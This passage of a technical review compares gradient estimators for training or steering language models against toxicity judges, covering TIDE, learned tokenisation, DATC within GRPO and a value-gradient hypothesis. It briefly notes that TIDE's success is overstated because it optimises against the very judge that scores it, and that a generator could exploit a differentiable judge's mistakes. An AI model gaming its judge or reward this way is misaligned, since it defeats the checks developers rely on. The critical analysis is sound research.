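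The table has no entry for a generator trained with a straight-through gradient. The closest result is from BOLT, where steering GPT-2 Large with such a gradient lowered the average maximum by 34%, compared with 43% for PPO and 53% for DPO in the table. The two tests seem roughly comparable, because MuCoLa scored almost the same in both. But this compares steering with training, so it provides little evidence about the gradient estimators.

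GPT-2 Large dates from 2019, has 774 million parameters and had no safety training. About a quarter of the prompts led to toxic text before tuning, so the score-function estimator had plenty of harmful samples to use. A current chat model would produce far fewer of them.

### Detoxification by finite differences

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, use a judge's scores to change the model's input instead of its weights. Their method, TIDE, adjusts the embeddings of the prompt X as follows:

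1. The model continues the prompt, and the judge returns a toxicity score Φ(X).
2. The method adds random noise μU to the embeddings, generates a new continuation and scores it. It repeats this with N different draws of U.
3. It estimates a gradient as the average of [Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)]/μ · U.
4. It takes a step of fixed length against this estimate, and limits how far the embeddings can turn from their original direction.
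5. It stops when the score falls below 0.5, or after ten rounds.

The method needs only scores from the judge, so Saglam and Kalogerias could use Perspective as the judge. The method changed the embeddings so little that converting each one back to its nearest token still gave the original prompt.

Tests of the method used 1,199 of the hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, with three continuations per prompt at a sampling temperature of 0.1. These are the results for GPT-2 Large. RAD uses a trained reward model to adjust token probabilities, with β setting the strength of the adjustment. DeStein edits the model's activations.

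| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.13 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.209 | 12.0% | 5.50 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.134 | 4.6% | 7.21 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 6.2% | 8.72 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.3% | 5.53 |

The 0.3% overstates TIDE's success, because TIDE keeps changing the input until Perspective's score falls below the threshold that defines a toxic continuation. When a different classifier, Detoxify, scored the same texts, TIDE's lead over RAD at similar perplexity shrank from 0.053 to 0.007. With Qwen3-4B, TIDE's lead on Detoxify was much larger, with a score of 0.091 against RAD's 0.237.

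Saglam and Kalogerias describe TIDE's direction as nearly optimal under smoothness assumptions they cannot verify, but the estimate is too noisy for this to mean much in practice. In GPT-2 Large, a ten-token prompt has 12,800 embedding values, while TIDE samples only eight random directions. Even with a perfectly smooth score, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient would be only about √(8/12,800), or 0.025. TIDE may therefore work mainly by trying many slightly different inputs until one gives an acceptable answer. In their sensitivity tests, more random directions did not steadily reduce toxicity, which fits this explanation.

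With GPT-2 Large, TIDE ran for an average of 3.17 rounds of nine continuations each, or about 29 continuations in total. The baselines do not include the least toxic of 29 ordinary samples, which would be a natural comparison. TIDE took 4.4 seconds per prompt on average, versus 0.6 for RAD. It also needs more computation at higher sampling temperatures, because each score then requires several continuations to average out the randomness.

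### A direct comparison in learned tokenisation

*You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (Dauncey and Wattenhofer, 2026) compares the two kinds of estimator on another discrete choice in a language model. The model reads text as bytes and, after each byte, either ends the token or continues it. Its middle layers process only the resulting tokens, about one for every five bytes. The loss is the usual next-byte prediction error.

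The plain score-function estimator was too noisy to learn from, so they made three changes:

- **A baseline from the early layers.** The model also predicts each byte before the tokens are formed. Subtracting the log-probability of this early prediction from that of the final one removes much of the difficulty that has nothing to do with token boundaries.
- **Discounting.** Each boundary gets less credit for later predictions, by a factor of 0.99 per byte. A prediction 100 bytes later counts for 37% of its value. This adds some bias but greatly reduces the noise.
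- **Centring.** At each position, the method subtracts the average result across the batch.

With 147 million parameters, the models had the following errors on held-out English text, in bits per byte (lower is better):

| How the model places boundaries | Error |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 1.376 |
| Straight-through, Nawrot and colleagues' design | 1.372 |
| Straight-through, H-Net | 1.386 |
| Fixed by a conventional tokeniser | 1.299 |
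| Score-function estimator | 1.297 |

The straight-through methods did about as well as evenly spaced boundaries, while the score-function estimator matched a conventional tokeniser. A simpler version of that estimator reached 1.280. On Python code, a smaller model had an error of 0.568 with the score-function estimator and 0.769 with H-Net.

These methods differ in more than their estimators. The straight-through designs combine bytes into tokens in their own ways, and H-Net's published advantages appeared at a much larger scale. The paper's standard errors cover variation between test texts but not between training runs.

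The conditions also favoured the score-function estimator. A new prediction error arrives after every byte, so the method can link each boundary to its effect on nearby errors. A harm classifier, by contrast, usually gives one score for a whole answer, and no early layer provides a baseline for that score. Dauncey and Wattenhofer do, however, expect straight-through methods to suit mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks. They argue that these models make so many choices per token that a score-function estimate would be too noisy.

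### Reward gradients inside GRPO

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, even though a few words may be responsible for most of the score. Hu and colleagues use a surrogate gradient to divide the credit more precisely. Their method, DATC, computes two vectors for each token of a finished answer. The vector g is the straight-through gradient of the reward with respect to the logits, and k is the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability. Their inner product,

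d = g · k,

predicts whether making the sampled token more likely would raise the reward.

In the earlier three-token trace, the generator drew the second token, and the straight-through gradient of the harm score was (−0.29, 0.26, 0.02). If the reward is the negative of the harm score, g is (0.29, −0.26, −0.02). With k = (−0.67, 0.76, −0.09), d is about −0.39, so making this token more likely should lower the reward. If the whole answer has a negative advantage A, GRPO already makes the token less likely, and DATC strengthens that update because A · d is positive.

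DATC turns the values of A · d into positive weights with a softmax over the answer's tokens, then scales the weights to average 1. For example, if four tokens have standardised values of 1, 0, 0 and −1, a softmax temperature of 1 gives weights of 2.14, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.29. In the main experiments, the weights were limited to between 0.25 and 4. GRPO then multiplies each token's advantage by its weight.

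DATC's surrogate gradient never reverses an individual token's update. Because the gradient passes only through the reward model, DATC avoids GRADE's long chain of derivatives but also ignores how a token influences later ones. Total GPU time rose by 5.7% to 9.1%.

Hu and colleagues trained four models on general instructions. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that GPT-4.1 preferred to reference answers. For DATC, it also gives the standard deviation over three training runs.

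| Starting model | AlpacaEval: GRPO | AlpacaEval: DATC | Arena-Hard: GRPO | Arena-Hard: DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 37.4 | 49.6 ± 1.1 | 28.5 | 39.3 ± 1.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 72.8 | 73.7 ± 1.6 | 73.6 | 74.9 ± 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 9.7 | 12.6 ± 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.1 ± 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 21.6 | 27.1 ± 1.3 | 8.4 | 9.4 ± 0.6 |

The gains were large for the Qwen base model but within one standard deviation for the instruction-tuned version. Seven human raters also compared answers from four methods, all applied to the Qwen base model. DATC's answer won on 65% of 120 prompts and GRPO's on 17%.

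Two variants tested whether the placement of the weights matters. Shuffling them among the tokens of each answer reduced the base model's AlpacaEval score to 32.6%, below ordinary GRPO. Replacing d with the product of the two vectors' lengths, which ignores whether they point the same way, reduced it to 1.5%, below the 7.0% the model scored before reinforcement learning. A bad weighting can therefore harm training even when the weights are positive and bounded, so DATC could make training worse if a harm classifier's gradients were misleading.

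Like other methods that use a reward gradient, DATC needs a differentiable reward model that shares the generator's vocabulary. In principle, an external harm judge or a human rating could supply the advantage, which determines which answers to reinforce, while a differentiable classifier with the generator's vocabulary supplied only the weights that divide the credit. Hu and colleagues did not test this, and they did not measure harmful output in any of their experiments.

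### The value-gradient hypothesis

Asadulaev and colleagues propose a closer link between the two families. Standard PPO has a value model, but PPO and GRPO also work well without one. They argue that this is because the backward pass already carries something like a value gradient, the derivative of expected future reward with respect to the model's internal state.

Suppose a continuous action equals a mean plus random noise, and training adjusts only the mean. The score-function estimator and the derivative taken through the sample then have the same average, because both are unbiased estimators of the same gradient. This result does not apply directly to tokens, because shifting a mean does not turn one word into another.

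For tokens, the hypothesis relies on attention, through which later positions in a transformer read the internal states of earlier ones. Backpropagation through fixed text can therefore carry a signal from later tokens to earlier states, and misses only the path through the choice of each token. Asadulaev and colleagues bound the missing part by

C · √(H/log K),

where H is the entropy of the token choice, K is the vocabulary size and C depends on the embeddings. They argue that it is usually small because language models are confident about most tokens.

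A choice can matter even when its bound is small. If the first token of an answer has a 1% chance of starting a harmful reply, its entropy is 0.056, and the bound is 0.07 · C for a vocabulary of 50,000. Yet that token may decide whether the whole answer is harmful. The score-function estimator accounts for this without differentiating through the choice. The missing part is an error relative to a smoothed version of the problem, and it does not bias GRPO relative to the true objective.

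The derivation also treats the final layer's state at one position as an input to the final layer at later positions. In a standard transformer, later positions receive only lower-layer states from earlier positions, so the argument would have to start from those states.

The hypothesis predicts that reinforcement learning helps most when a model transmits a strong value-gradient signal and still has room to improve. The formula for the second factor, with R as the reward and α as a positive constant, is

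(1/α) log E[e^(αR)] − E[R].

With α = 1 and a reward of 1 for harmless answers and 0 for harmful ones, the formula gives 0.12 when half the answers are harmful and 0.004 when 1% are, so it predicts little benefit from further training once harmful answers are rare.

Asadulaev and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 checkpoints of a billion-parameter language model. The model had to copy one of four labels, and the reward was the probability it gave to the correct one. The predicted and actual gains had a rank correlation of about 0.60. But the answer is a single token and the reward is a smooth function of the logits, so the test avoids the main difficulty of long sampled texts. They describe the setup as partly toy-like.

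### Choosing a method

The choice of method often depends on which judge is available. If only people, a keyword filter or another company's model can recognise the harm, using a surrogate gradient would require a differentiable imitation of that judge, and the generator could exploit the imitation's mistakes. GRPO can instead use the original judge's scores, and DPO can use its comparisons.

If a suitable classifier exists, the best estimator then depends on how many choices share one score. Straight-through is easiest to justify when a smooth loss depends on many small choices at once, as in expert routing or rounded weights. The score-function estimator does better when feedback follows soon after each choice. Neither works well for a long answer with a single harm score. A method like DATC could help most in that case, if the classifier's slopes are reliable.

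When harmful answers are already rare, GRPO samples too few of them, and straight-through can update the generator in the wrong direction. DPO is then the better choice if developers can collect realistic harmful answers. If developers cannot change the model's weights, they can generate several answers and keep the safest, or use a method such as TIDE if they have access to the input embeddings.
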